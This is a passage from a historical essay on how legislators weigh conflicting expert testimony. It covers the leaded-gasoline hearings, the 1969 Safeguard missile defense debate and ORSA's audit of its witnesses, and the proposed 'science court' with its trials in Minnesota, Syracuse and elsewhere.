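Patterson also answered several of Kehoe's claims. In Needleman's extracts from the testimony, he gave average blood lead levels of 0.17 parts per million in cities and 0.11 outside them, and attributed the difference to the air. On Cincinnati, he said that the back of the page Kehoe had quoted gave figures from a separate national air-sampling network showing that lead was rising. Anyone with the page could have made this support check. Patterson also objected that the Public Health Service had worked with the lead industry on a survey of three cities that did not distinguish typical from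 natural lead levels. When Muskie asked whether making that distinction was a logical approach, Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

Patterson's evidence of harm was weaker. He argued that the body responds to a poison gradually, so classical lead poisoning must be the extreme end of a range of effects. This was plausible and turned out to be right, but he had not measured the effects in people. His city average was also only about a fifth of Kehoe's threshold (0.8 parts per million in the same units). A senator could have accepted all of Patterson's measurements and still agreed with Kehoe that nobody had shown that ordinary exposure made people ill.

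### How lead came out of gasoline

The hearings did not lead directly to any limit on lead. The bill before the subcommittee extended the Clean Air Act, and the Senate passed it 80–0 that July, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1966* (1966).

The Clean Air Act of 1970 did much more, and Bridbord and Hanson credit Muskie with its passage. Carmakers planned to meet the new pollution limits with catalytic converters. Because lead ruins these converters, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required lead-free gasoline for cars that had them. This would eventually have removed most of the lead from gasoline, whether or not Kehoe was right about lead's effects on people.

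A limit based on health, which would also cover older cars, was harder to justify. The EPA paid for an assessment by the National Academy of Sciences, whose committee made Kehoe a consultant and left Patterson out. The committee also had scientists from DuPont and Ethyl help write the report, a conflict like the one that arose when a contractor helped grade its own Patriot missile. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead at concentrations below 2 micrograms per cubic meter added to lead in the blood.

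The EPA first proposed a limit meant to keep the air below that same level. Industry witnesses attacked the evidence, and they had a point, because the existing studies had not separated air from other sources of lead. The agency rebuilt its case around roadside dirt and dust, which children swallow. After an environmental group won a court order forcing a decision, the EPA issued its rule in December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions from cars by 60 to 65 percent between 1971 and 1980.

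As lead use fell, researchers could check whether the lead in people's blood fell too. *Chronological Trend in Blood Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest, Pirkle and colleagues, 1983) used blood samples that a national survey took throughout those years. Average blood lead fell by 37 percent while lead in gasoline fell by 50 percent. *Relation of pediatric blood lead levels to lead in gasoline* (Billick, Curran and Shier, 1980) had already found that blood lead was closely associated with lead in gasoline among children in New York City between 1970 and 1976.

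If gasoline originally supplied a share $g$ of the lead in the average person's blood, and its contribution fell in proportion to its use, then halving its use removed $0.5g$. If gasoline also caused the whole national decline, then $0.5g = 0.37$ and $g = 0.74$, or about three quarters. That is probably too high if people were also getting less lead from other sources, but even half of it would be a large contribution. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) reports that lead in hair from the Salt Lake City area has fallen about 100-fold since before the EPA existed, but gasoline may not explain all of that decline either, because nearby lead smelters also closed.

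Showing that the lead did harm took separate research. Needleman led one of the best-known studies, *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979), which compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The children with more lead did significantly worse on intelligence and attention tests, and none of the 39 other variables the researchers examined could explain the differences. Scientists now recognize no safe level of lead, according to the review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

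Needleman believes that Muskie's questioning began the government's move away from complacency about lead. Needleman took part in the later dispute, but the transcript partly supports him. In it, Kehoe conceded that his colleagues disagreed, that nobody had repeated his central experiments and that lead in the air would probably rise. These concessions exposed his overconfidence, but they did not establish whether he was wrong about the harm or whether his income had influenced him. The evidence that he was wrong came mostly from measurements that the lead industry did not control.

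Even Patterson had taken some money from an interested party, the American Petroleum Institute. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, he recalled that visitors from Ethyl had tried to buy him out with research funds, and that he had responded with a lecture predicting the end of their business. Afterward, the Petroleum Institute and the Public Health Service let his contracts lapse.

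## The 1969 missile defense hearings and the audit of the witnesses

Unlike Muskie's subcommittee, the senators who considered the Safeguard missile defense three years later had plenty of experts to choose from. But the experts contradicted each other, and nearly all had taken a side before the hearings began.

### How the experts came to take sides

In January 1967, every past and current presidential science adviser and director of defense research met President Johnson at the White House. As Doty recounts the meeting, Johnson wanted to know whether a nationwide missile defense would work against a Soviet attack, and whether to build one. None of the experts favored building it. A minority supported a thin defense against China, and nobody asked about defending the Minuteman missiles alone.

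That September McNamara announced the thin defense, called Sentinel, and Congress soon funded it. The public paid little attention until the army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. By then many of the experts who had failed to stop the system from inside the government had left office, and they joined the citizens' groups opposing it. The new Nixon administration halted the work for a review. On March 14, 1969, it announced Safeguard, which regrouped essentially the same equipment to protect some of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. The Federation of American Scientists thought the administration had chosen this purpose largely because few people could object to defending the country's deterrent.

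Doty points out that officials and advisory committees settle most technical disputes before legislators hear of them. The few that become public are the ones nobody managed to settle, and by then most of the experts have taken sides. If he is right, neutral advice will usually be hardest to find on the questions where a legislature most needs it.

In a letter that the Washington Post quoted in February 1969, Secretary of the Army Stanley Resor told the Secretary of Defense that his staff would contact outside scientists who might write articles supporting Sentinel, and would give them "all possible assistance."

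### The hearings and the vote

The Senate Armed Services Committee held one-sided hearings in 1968 but heard both sides in the spring of 1969. Its witnesses included Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, and Rathjens and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who opposed it. This was an improvement, but much of the argument took place outside the hearings, and nobody was responsible for seeing that each objection got an answer. Foster took up one of Wohlstetter's main assumptions in a speech in Dallas in May, and Rathjens disputed it in a letter to the New York Times in June. Two other leading opponents, the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg, made their case in a book and did not testify to the committee.

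Doty also blames haste and the way the committee found its witnesses. Members already committed to one side strongly influenced the choice, which left little room for less partisan witnesses.

In August the Senate split 50–50 on the critical test vote, and the Vice President's vote gave Nixon a 51–50 victory.

### Why one expert said 5 percent and another said 25

During the hearings, one senator reportedly asked how scientists, who were supposed to know the truth, could make such different predictions. The Minuteman estimates differed because the scientists had put different assumptions into a simple calculation.

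The Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to build about 50 of its large SS-9 missiles a year and to have 420 by the mid-1970s. If each carried three separately aimed warheads, there would be 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos. In April, Wohlstetter added that the Soviets might *reprogram* their missiles during the attack, so that when one failed, another would be assigned its target.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not reproduce either man's calculation. Suppose that 740 silos are each the target of one warhead and 260 are each the target of two. A missile works 80 percent of the time, and a warhead that arrives has a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo. One warhead therefore destroys its silo with probability $0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$, which leaves the silo a 0.24 chance of surviving. If failures are independent, a silo attacked twice has a chance of $0.24^2$. The expected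 number of survivors is

$$740 \times 0.24 + 260 \times 0.24^2 \approx 193$$

or about 19 percent of the force.

Now suppose the attacker immediately notices and replaces every failure. About 1,008 of the 1,260 warheads work, enough to put one on each silo. A silo then survives only if that warhead fails to destroy it, so about 5 percent survive. The next table keeps missile reliability at 80 percent and varies the other assumptions.

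| Warheads | Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Failed missiles replaced | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,260 | 95% | None | 19% |
| 1,260 | 95% | All | 5% |
| 1,260 | 80% | None | 30% |
| 1,260 | 80% | All | 20% |
| 2,000 | 95% | None | 6% |

Every row can be calculated with high school mathematics, as Doty said of the real calculations, but it is hard to decide which row describes the Soviet Union in 1975.

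Wohlstetter called the methods of reprogramming well known. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to believe the Soviets used such a technique and did not think the United States did either. Doty thought it very unlikely that anyone would rely on it in a first strike. The attacker would have to choose standby missiles, change their targeting instructions and possibly make internal adjustments, all within seconds. The attacker could be confident that this would work only after extensive tests in which many missiles were fired together.

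The 95 percent figure also needed evidence, as Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner argued in a later reply to their critics, which a senator had printed in the Congressional Record (1971). Soviet planners would presumably want to be very sure of their weapons before starting a nuclear war. To be 90 percent confident of a success rate of at least 95 percent, they would need about 45 successful tests in a row. If 3 or 4 percent of the tests failed, they would need hundreds.

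Two of Wohlstetter's defenders, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, had a good answer to part of this. In a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*, they wrote that he had also done the calculation without reprogramming, assuming instead that each missile carried more, smaller warheads, and had reached essentially the same result. They said that the opponents had never dealt with this calculation. The last row of the table shows how the results could be similar, although smaller warheads would have to be more accurate to have the same chance of destroying a silo.

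Rathjens and his colleagues pointed out in turn that the Pentagon's own first estimate for an attack with multiple warheads had been 20 percent survival. The Pentagon moved toward 5 percent only after Wohlstetter had produced that figure. They asked why, and the society that later audited the testimony did not find out. The Pentagon may have had new intelligence, or it may have wanted a better argument. A senator could have asked Foster for both calculations and a list of what had changed between them.

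A senator could also have asked Wohlstetter and Rathjens to redo their calculations with each other's assumptions. If both had done the arithmetic correctly, each would have reproduced the other's original answer, and the committee would have known which assumptions to ask about. Wohlstetter did some of this himself when he listed the differences between his analysis and Rathjens's. Senators still could not have judged whether the Soviets could reprogram a missile in seconds, but they could have learned that nobody had shown they could, and that reasonable estimates ranged from about 5 percent to 25 percent or more.

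### Whether Safeguard would have helped

Rathjens could have been right to oppose Safeguard even if he was wrong about the 25 percent figure. He told the Armed Services Committee that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some point in the 1970s, and that Safeguard would do very little to help it survive whenever that happened.

Safeguard depended on a few large, expensive radars. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had served on both the Pentagon's and the President's science boards in 1969, argued in his letter in *Reactions* that the Soviets could destroy the two radars that defended Minuteman. They could do this with some of their many smaller missiles, which were too inaccurate to threaten the silos. They could also send more warheads than Safeguard had interceptors.

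Safeguard would therefore matter only if the size of the Soviet force fell within a certain range. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a small force without Safeguard, and a large force would overwhelm it. Doty said it would be most useful against about 500 SS-9s, the number Wohlstetter had assumed. Rathjens and his colleagues said the Pentagon had picked its figure of 420 just as carefully.

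A rough calculation shows why the range might be narrow. At 50 new missiles a year with three warheads each, the Soviet Union would add 150 warheads a year. If Safeguard could stop 100 warheads, the Soviets could make up for that in about eight months by building at the rate the Pentagon already expected. The real number of interceptors was secret, so it was hard for anyone outside the government to do this calculation properly.

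Hoeber and McGarvey objected that opponents were comparing a growing Soviet force with a fixed defense, when the United States could enlarge Safeguard too. Garwin answered that the Senate was deciding whether to pay for the system as proposed. A climber who needs to descend 300 feet and is sold a 200-foot rope has reason to feel cheated, even if the shop could have sold him a longer one. Some opponents, including Panofsky, wanted a different defense with smaller radars designed to protect silos.

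The Pentagon soon moved toward their view. In its 1970 statement to Congress, it admitted that the threat could turn out to be considerably larger than Safeguard was designed to handle. It also said that if the defense had to grow, small new radars would cost less than more of Safeguard's large ones.

Doty divides the decision into three questions: whether Minuteman needed protecting, whether Safeguard would protect it, and whether having Safeguard would be politically useful even if it worked badly. The last question was about Safeguard's value as a bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union. Senators were well qualified to judge that, but by his account nobody seriously challenged the administration on it.

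Supporters of Safeguard disagreed about its purpose. That August, IEEE Spectrum (1969), an engineering magazine, published arguments against missile defense by Rathjens and for it by the strategist Donald Brennan. According to Rathjens and his colleagues, Brennan supported Safeguard largely because he wanted a nationwide defense against a massive Soviet attack. Nixon had said in March that he could not provide such a defense. A senator persuaded by Brennan would therefore have been voting for Safeguard in the hope of getting a defense that Nixon had not offered.

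### A professional society judges the witnesses

In November 1969, three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research uses mathematics and data to help people run complex activities, and it grew out of military work in the Second World War. Wohlstetter suggested that the society consider how vulnerable Minuteman was, and said it need not take up every issue in the debate.

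The society appointed a committee, which followed this suggestion closely. It published its findings in September 1971, as a long appendix to a set of professional guidelines. They included the following:

- Rathjens had misread a Pentagon chart and wrongly described how he had used it with other data to get his estimate.
- He had charged too much of Safeguard's cost to the defense of Minuteman.
- Wiesner and Weinberg had used too low a figure for the chance that a Soviet warhead would destroy a silo, and had wrongly said that it came from the Defense Department.
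- All three had dismissed reprogramming without good reason.

Some of these criticisms were correct. Rathjens conceded that he had read the chart in ordinary miles when it was in nautical miles, but said the right units led to the same estimate. He also admitted having said that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviets could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had assumed they could not replace 15 percent of the failures. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the debate in 1969, thought Rathjens had at first overstated how safe Minuteman was. But Margolis added that Rathjens had publicly retreated from this position two months before the Senate voted, and the committee did not mention it.

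The finding about the Defense Department figure was the most useful kind for a layperson, because it came from a support check. Such checks could also have caught mistakes on the other side. Foster told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had discussed Safeguard with the President's Science Advisory Committee before the decision. Garwin, a member of the advisory committee, said that Foster first brought it to them on March 17, three days after Nixon announced it. The ORSA committee overlooked this, although it caught Foster misdescribing what Wiesner's book proposed.

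The committee's larger failing was to spend most of 63 pages on whether Minuteman was in danger and how people had calculated it. It left fewer than two pages at the end for the basic issue of how easily an attacker could counter the defense, which it noted the administration had mostly avoided. The committee still concluded that the administration's shortcomings nowhere equaled the opponents'. It could not have known this, because it had hardly examined the part of the debate where the opponents were strongest.

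The committee also proposed a rule for such debates, under which supporters of missile defense would have to show that it was desirable in one reasonable set of future circumstances, while opponents would have to show that it was undesirable in all of them. Like Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline, this largely decided the answer, because almost any weapon would be useful in some imaginable war. Garwin drew a comparison with car insurance, which is worth having in some possible futures. Whether to buy it depends on how likely those futures are and how much the insurance costs. Even R. Stanley La Vallee, an ORSA member who welcomed the inquiry, thought the rule put too much of the burden on the opponents.

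### The quarrel over the audit

ORSA's council voted 8–5 to publish the report. According to the Federation of American Scientists, two of the eight had helped write it. The five who voted against argued that a professional society should not act like a court for individuals. *Ethics in the practice of operations research* (Engel, 2001) lists the report's six authors, who included Engel, the journal's editor Hugh Miser, and Howard Berger. Berger had been a Defense Department official during the debate, and the federation also reported that Rathjens had once removed Berger from a position at a research institute. Berger was a very poor choice for an impartial panel, though this does not show that his judgments were wrong.

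Robert Machol, the society's president, defended the report. He wrote that it had received far more review and editing than an ordinary paper and called the objection that nobody had refereed it "specious." He also distinguished the guidelines, which the council had adopted as the society's position, from the appendixes, which it had only agreed to publish. His foreword thanked all the witnesses as public-spirited people who had worked without pay. Miser added that the society had invited Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner to take part, sent them a complete draft four months before publication and offered to print their comments, but they refused.

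The case for some kind of audit was reasonable. Paul Gottfried, another letter writer, pointed out that nobody referees newspapers or the transcripts of hearings. A witness who relies on a professional reputation to persuade Congress can therefore make careless claims that a scientific journal's referees would have caught. Even some critics of the report praised the guidelines, which GAO later printed as an appendix to a report to Congress on computerized war games.

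Garwin objected mainly to the procedure. He said ORSA had acted like a court with no rules or jurisdiction set in advance. Since any court sometimes reaches the wrong verdict, someone able to convene it repeatedly could seriously harm opponents who had behaved well. Doty added that none of the people ORSA criticized were members, and that its most severe findings, such as whether someone had misread a chart, required no expertise in operations research. Miser noted that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as a specialty in a directory of scientists. Doty also thought such inquiries would make people less willing to advise Congress.

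Philip Morse, ORSA's first president, thought that both the audit and the quarrel over percentages missed the point. He had directed the US Navy's operations research group in the Second World War, when analysts could compare their predictions with what happened in battle. Weapons were usually about a third as effective as their designers had estimated. Until the analysts had combat data, their predictions could be wrong by as much as a factor of ten.

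The estimates of 5 and 25 percent differ only by a factor of five. By Morse's standard, neither calculation was precise enough to show that the other was wrong, and reading the Pentagon's chart more precisely would not have helped. He concluded that the choice of assumptions was a matter of experience and judgment, and that members of Congress could judge a witness's experience as well as any technical expert. He preferred the judgment of people who had broad experience evaluating strategic weapons, such as presidential science advisers. That would have favored the opponents, who had more former science advisers on their side, although long experience can also give someone a settled position to defend.

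The audit came two years too late to inform the 1969 vote, but politicians quickly used it. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading supporter of Safeguard, placed the critical appendix in the Congressional Record. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to Nixon, wrote to congratulate Machol and predicted that expert witnesses would be more careful in future. The New York Times headline mentioned faults on both sides, but the Washington Post's was "Colleagues Criticize Anti-ABM Scientists." *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, a newspaper column that backed the report, treated it as a finding of deliberate dishonesty, although the committee had criticized methods and assumptions and had made no finding about motives.

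According to Doty, among the people he knew who understood the subject well, every opponent of missile defense criticized the report and all but one of the supporters approved of it. A senator who asked them about it would therefore have learned which side they were on but almost nothing about whether the report was sound. Doty also described several experienced policymakers who did not know the technology, read the report carefully, and concluded that it made a strong case against the scientists. They could follow its argument about the errors, but may not have known enough to see how much of the debate it had left out.

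The hearings probably did more good. In 1970 Senator John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, was persuaded that the part of Safeguard meant to defend large areas of the country was inadequate, and he led the effort to cut it. Doty also reports a common view that the debate had made Congress more skeptical of complex new systems and so helped defeat the supersonic airliner. In *The ORSA Guidelines Report* (1982), Machol called the debate "salutary," partly because the public had never before had a full airing of the technical arguments in such a decision. That seems right compared with the one-sided hearings of 1968, but "full" is too generous, since Safeguard's supporters had said so little about whether it would work.

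### Doty's suggestions

Doty wanted to keep the questioning by qualified people but drop the public judgment of individuals. At the start of each two-year Congress, a committee would identify the big technical issues it was likely to face and hire a small, balanced group of respected experts as consultants. The consultants would agree not to speak publicly on those issues or advise anyone else about them. They would help choose the witnesses, question them at the hearing and demand written answers to any questions left open. If the witnesses still disagreed, the consultants could recommend another session. Afterward they would give the committee a written assessment.

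Consultants could have helped in 1969 by tracing the gap between 5 and 25 percent to its assumptions before the vote, and by pressing supporters to say how many extra Soviet warheads it would take to defeat Safeguard. They would also be harder to impress with a polished but evasive answer.

Doty's second suggestion was to ask an outside body such as the National Academy of Sciences for a report, as the House science committee had done in 1965 and 1967. The Academy had chosen panels with a balance of views. Each member wrote a paper and then had to defend it in private before the others, which led many to revise their papers. The recommendations eventually became the basis for legislation reorganizing the National Science Foundation. The subjects of those reports were less urgent and less bitterly disputed than missile defense, and Doty admitted that they allowed a more leisurely approach.

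He rejected giving hearings the full procedures of a court, an idea others later developed into proposals for a "science court." A congressional committee would have to immerse itself in technical detail as a judge does, and he thought this would paralyze decision-making.

Under Doty's plan, a committee in 1969 could have found balance only by hiring consultants from both sides, because no neutral experts were left, and those consultants might have behaved in private as the witnesses did in public. Hiring them before an issue became heated would help, but the missile defense dispute had been growing for a decade. The plan also depends on the committee wanting an independent assessment. A chairman who had been content to hear only one side in 1968 could have hired consultants from only one side too.

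## The science court: a trial procedure for disputed facts

Doty feared that a congressional committee would be unable to do its work if it had to run its hearings like trials. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, of the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, wanted to hold the trial outside the committee. Scientists would hear the technical dispute and publish their findings, and legislators would then decide what to do about them.

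### Kantrowitz's three principles

Kantrowitz put the idea to a House subcommittee in March 1967 and published it in the journal *Science* the same year. He was worried about what he called mixed decisions (Jurs, *Science Court*, 2010). These are partly scientific and partly political or moral, and governments often have to make them before scientists agree on the facts. Governments usually turned to a committee of scientific advisers, but Kantrowitz objected that the members often had preconceived ideas and did not have to answer to the public.

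He proposed three principles. The new body should decide only the scientific questions and leave the political and moral ones to others. Nobody should be both advocate and judge, because someone who has argued for one answer is badly placed to rule on it. The judges should publish their findings so that others can use them and hold the judges to account. The society that later audited the Safeguard witnesses broke the second principle by putting a former Defense Department official on its panel.

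In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination and suggested that a group of distinguished people devote themselves to judging. By then he had an ally in Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University with degrees in physics and engineering, who had independently published a very similar proposal in 1973. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls the New York Times printing an advertisement in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power, and on another day one in which hundreds supported it. As Goldman's arithmetic shows, counting the signatures would tell a reader little if the signers took their views from one another.

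Kantrowitz called his invention the Institution for Scientific Judgment. The journalist Daniel Greenberg renamed it the "science court" in a mocking article in February 1976, and his term stuck. Kantrowitz and Mazur came to think the name had done the idea a lot of harm.

### The procedure of 1976

President Ford's administration set up a task force to work out the details, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. Its interim report appeared in Science in August 1976. The procedure went roughly as follows:

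1. The organizers choose an issue that the government has to decide and that depends on disputed facts. The National Science Foundation would pay for the first case.
2. Interested groups apply to argue each side. The court picks one advocate, or *case manager*, for each, much as an agency picks a contractor.
3. The organizers appoint at least three judges. These are established scientists from fields next to the disputed one, with no known bias on the issue. A referee, who is a scientist with a lawyer to advise him, runs the proceedings.
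4. Each case manager submits statements of fact with the evidence for them. The referee tries to get rid of vague wording and hidden policy recommendations.
5. Each side says which of the other's statements it disputes. The rest go on a list of agreed facts.
6. The case managers cross-examine each other in public on the statements still in dispute.
7. The judges publish a report with the agreed statements, their findings on the disputed ones, and the questions that nobody can yet answer. They may suggest research, but they do not recommend a policy.

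Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, gives saccharin as an example. The court would say whether the sweetener causes cancer in people and, if so, how much and under what circumstances, but not whether to ban it.

Mazur thought the list of agreed facts was the task force's most important addition, because it would be useful even if the judges heard no arguments. It would also have discouraged evasion. In 1969, supporters of Safeguard could testify without rebutting the main technical objections to it. In a science court, those objections would have gone on the agreed list unless someone challenged them.

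Legislators could have checked that both sides had been free to answer and that no judge had a stake in the outcome, but they would still have had to trust that the judges had reasoned well. According to *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000), the task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" and hoped only to give urgent decisions a defensible technical basis.

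### Support in 1976 and silence in 1977

About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976 to discuss the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as its best-known critic but, by Mazur's account, endorsed a trial of it after Kantrowitz charmed her over lunch. Kantrowitz thought that most of those present favored the plan, while a reporter for Nature wrote that the meeting hadn't really decided anything.

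By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific societies had endorsed the experiment, and both presidential candidates had supported the principle. The National Science Foundation was reportedly preparing to take bids. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the plans faded within months.

Mazur's explanation is that the new White House had other priorities, not that it was hostile. Kantrowitz thought that politicians of both parties had praised the court in their campaigns and then realized it would limit their freedom to state the facts as they wanted. A 1993 report issued under Vice President Gore gave a third reason, which was doubt that anyone could separate scientific issues from policy. Kantrowitz was defending his own invention, but his explanation fits how legislators had behaved before. In 1968, a Senate committee heard only one side on missile defense, though it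 could easily have invited the other.

### The power line in Minnesota

The court came closest to a full trial in a dispute over a 172-mile, high-voltage power line that two utilities wanted to build across western Minnesota. According to Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 news report that also covered the science court, federal agencies refused to let the line follow interstate highways because it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The utilities then planned a route diagonally across many farmers' fields.

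Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976 and had to deal with the protests. His staff identified three complaints: the farmers were getting too little money, the utilities might not have followed the law in choosing the route, and the line might be dangerous. The staff thought the courts and the legislature should handle the first two. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third, and the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

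The utilities and Governor Perpich wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider also whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go, how it would affect farming, and the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for a public purpose. They also wanted Perpich to be the judge instead of a panel of scientists. Perpich turned down both of the farmers' demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

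Barry Casper, a physicist at Carleton College in Minnesota, and his colleague Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed farmers in the protest. They concluded that the farmers' main grievance was having to give up their land, without their consent, for a social need that they doubted was real. The farmers talked about health partly because official procedures such as environmental impact statements gave them a chance to, and partly because an uncertain danger helps to recruit supporters. A science court would therefore have spent its time on a secondary issue.

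Perpich's assistant Ronnie Brooks disagreed, saying that health and safety were by far the main issues people had raised. Both accounts could be true, since people often raise whichever complaint officials are prepared to hear. Casper also had a side in the dispute, and he campaigned for lieutenant governor in 1978 on the power line and related issues. He and his running mate won 20 percent of the primary vote. Not all the protesters opposed the court. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* lists articles in a December 1977 protest newsletter that encouraged a science court along with a halt to construction.

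Kantrowitz replied that the broader forum was possible, provided the science court handled only the facts behind each issue. That would have met some of the farmers' demands. The court could have taken up the hard factual question of how much electricity the region would use in ten years, which bears on whether the line was needed, but the answer would not have settled whether a farmer should have to give up a field.

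*Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980), a study of the Minnesota case, concludes that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once the public has joined the dispute. If that is right, the court would be least useful for the questions legislators usually face.

### Eleven fusion reactors and a breast x-ray

Kantrowitz also pointed out that Perpich had no power to make anyone take part. The federal agency that became the Department of Energy did have that power, and in the spring of 1977 it ran the closest thing to a working science court. It wanted to know which of eleven unconventional fusion reactor designs deserved more research money, and officials believed that ordinary peer review would take too long.

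Each design had Advocates, who had usually helped to develop it, and Critics, whose job was to find its weak points. A panel of physicists, reactor specialists and a representative of the utility industry then scored the design on its physics, the technology it would need and how desirable the finished reactor would be. James Decker, who chaired the organizing committee, was generally pleased and thought the close examination of each issue was worth more than the total scores. Some Critics had not understood their role or taken it seriously, but others came to support a design when its Advocates produced convincing evidence.

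The Advocates were experts whose research money was at stake, yet the procedure seems to have worked. But the agency had its own physicists and engineers, so it was hardly a lay decision-maker. The subject was also obscure enough that nobody outside the field had taken sides.

Kantrowitz claimed another success for the science court, although in this case the court never met. In early 1977 the editor of the Journal of the National Cancer Institute proposed a science court on routine breast x-rays, because doctors had no agreed guidelines. Professional societies then agreed on guidelines, and the editor reported that the possibility of a court had been enough to make them do so.

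### Mazur's exchange at Syracuse

Mazur tried the early steps of the procedure on another power line dispute, in New York State. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse, had warned that the electromagnetic fields around 765-kilovolt lines might harm people. Four other experts were prominent in arguing that the fields were safe. The two sides had testified in the same regulatory hearings, but between 1974 and 1977 they had almost no direct contact.

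Mazur acted as referee and wrote to each expert for help in listing the disputed facts. He, Marino and Becker later described the results in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*. Becker and Marino's first list had three claims: that the fields can cause biological effects in people, that they are likely to do so near the lines, and that nobody can show that the likely effects are harmless.

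The experts on the other side complained, with good reason, that these claims were vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no cutoff, and to refute the first claim, someone would have to prove that no effect of any kind was possible. Mazur and his coauthors compare this to a claim that five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. No study can rule out every conceivable illness, so a careful panel could never reject the claim, and the public might start to worry about apple juice.

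A claim can be vague even when it includes a number. An opponent of the supersonic airliner wanted a science court to consider whether its exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent." Even a tiny reduction would make that claim true.

Becker and Marino then rewrote their list. They now claimed that people exposed to a line of a specified design, for as little as five years, would differ from unexposed people in their growth, signs of stress, nervous and heart function, and behavior. They suggested measures for each, such as weight, blood pressure and reaction time. Researchers could test the claim by comparing these measures in the two groups.

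Two of the four experts who defended the lines found the new list specific enough to disagree with, and one did not comment. The fourth said it was still almost impossible to judge. He wanted Becker and Marino to specify the field strength, the length of exposure and every measure they would count, so that they could not keep adding measures if the first results showed nothing.

His last request mattered more than a layperson might think. Becker and Marino had named 18 measures as examples. Suppose that the fields do nothing, and that researchers use the conventional threshold for statistical significance, which gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

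$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

A harmless power line would then fail the test more than half the time. A legislator who heard only that scientists had found "a significant difference" could not know this.

The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have biological effects, but he told Mazur that he had never held that view.

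Mazur stopped there, since he had shown that a referee could get hostile experts to state their factual disagreements clearly. He could not have held a debate anyway, because the experts who defended the lines refused to take part. One said adversarial argument was "anti-science." Others feared a debate would give Marino's arguments credit they didn't deserve, or that an untried court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the nation's power grid. The Syracuse exchange therefore tested only the referee's job, and two of the three people who wrote it up had been parties to the dispute.

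### Whether the court needs judges

Kantrowitz later held full sessions at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Dartmouth College. They dealt with whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State, had made people ill, and whether the "Star Wars" missile defense could work. He ran them like college seminars, with an audience of students, professors and members of the public, and kept policy out of the discussion. Mazur says they worked well and most of the audience seemed to find them educational. Mazur was a colleague of Kantrowitz, however, and nobody measured whether the audience ended up better informed.

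In 1993 Mazur drew four lessons from all these trials:

- Participants never had serious trouble separating questions of fact from questions of policy.
- Experts who compared their positions point by point disagreed much less than they, or anyone else, had expected.
- Nobody could settle the disagreements that remained, usually because the necessary data did not exist.
- The side that was losing the political fight always wanted to take part, and the side that was winning always needed prodding.

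The third lesson led him to conclude, to his surprise, that judges were unnecessary if they were only ever going to report that the question was unanswerable for now. A referee could instead help the two sides list what they agreed on and what they did not, and policymakers would find both lists useful. The Washington lawyer Don Scroggin had already suggested a similar "conflict-clarifying conference," arguing that general agreement is the only acceptable test of a scientific fact.

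Mazur probably generalized too far from a few trials. Some technical disputes before Congress did have answers. Rathjens had misread a Pentagon chart, and national air-sampling figures contradicted Kehoe's account of lead in the air over Cincinnati. A panel of scientists could have ruled on either point quickly. If agreement is the only test, an expert with a stake in the outcome can keep an inconvenient fact off the agreed list by refusing to accept it. A legislator would see one more disputed statement and could not tell whether the dispute was reasonable.

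Field also doubts that the court could do without judges. People who are happy with the way things are usually don't bargain until they might lose, so getting them to bargain may take a third party with the power to declare their evidence inadequate. Experts in the university trials may have agreed on so much because they expected to defend their remaining claims in public.

### Objections and replies

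**Facts and values.** Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter is already a political act, and that facts become important only alongside other considerations. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin raised the same objection. Mazur called this objection a red herring. He granted that values run through all human discussion, but thought the court needed to exclude only the policy preferences in dispute between the two sides. People can ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal caused illness without first agreeing on what to do for the residents. Kantrowitz added in his 1995 essay *The Separation of Facts* that letting anyone's values determine which facts to accept departs from science.

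Mazur is right that people can usually word a question neutrally, but Casper was asking who gets to choose the question. The Minnesota dispute supports Casper on that point, because the governor and the farmers never agreed on what the court should decide. Letting both sides submit questions would help, though in Minnesota the court would have had to accept some that no scientist could answer.

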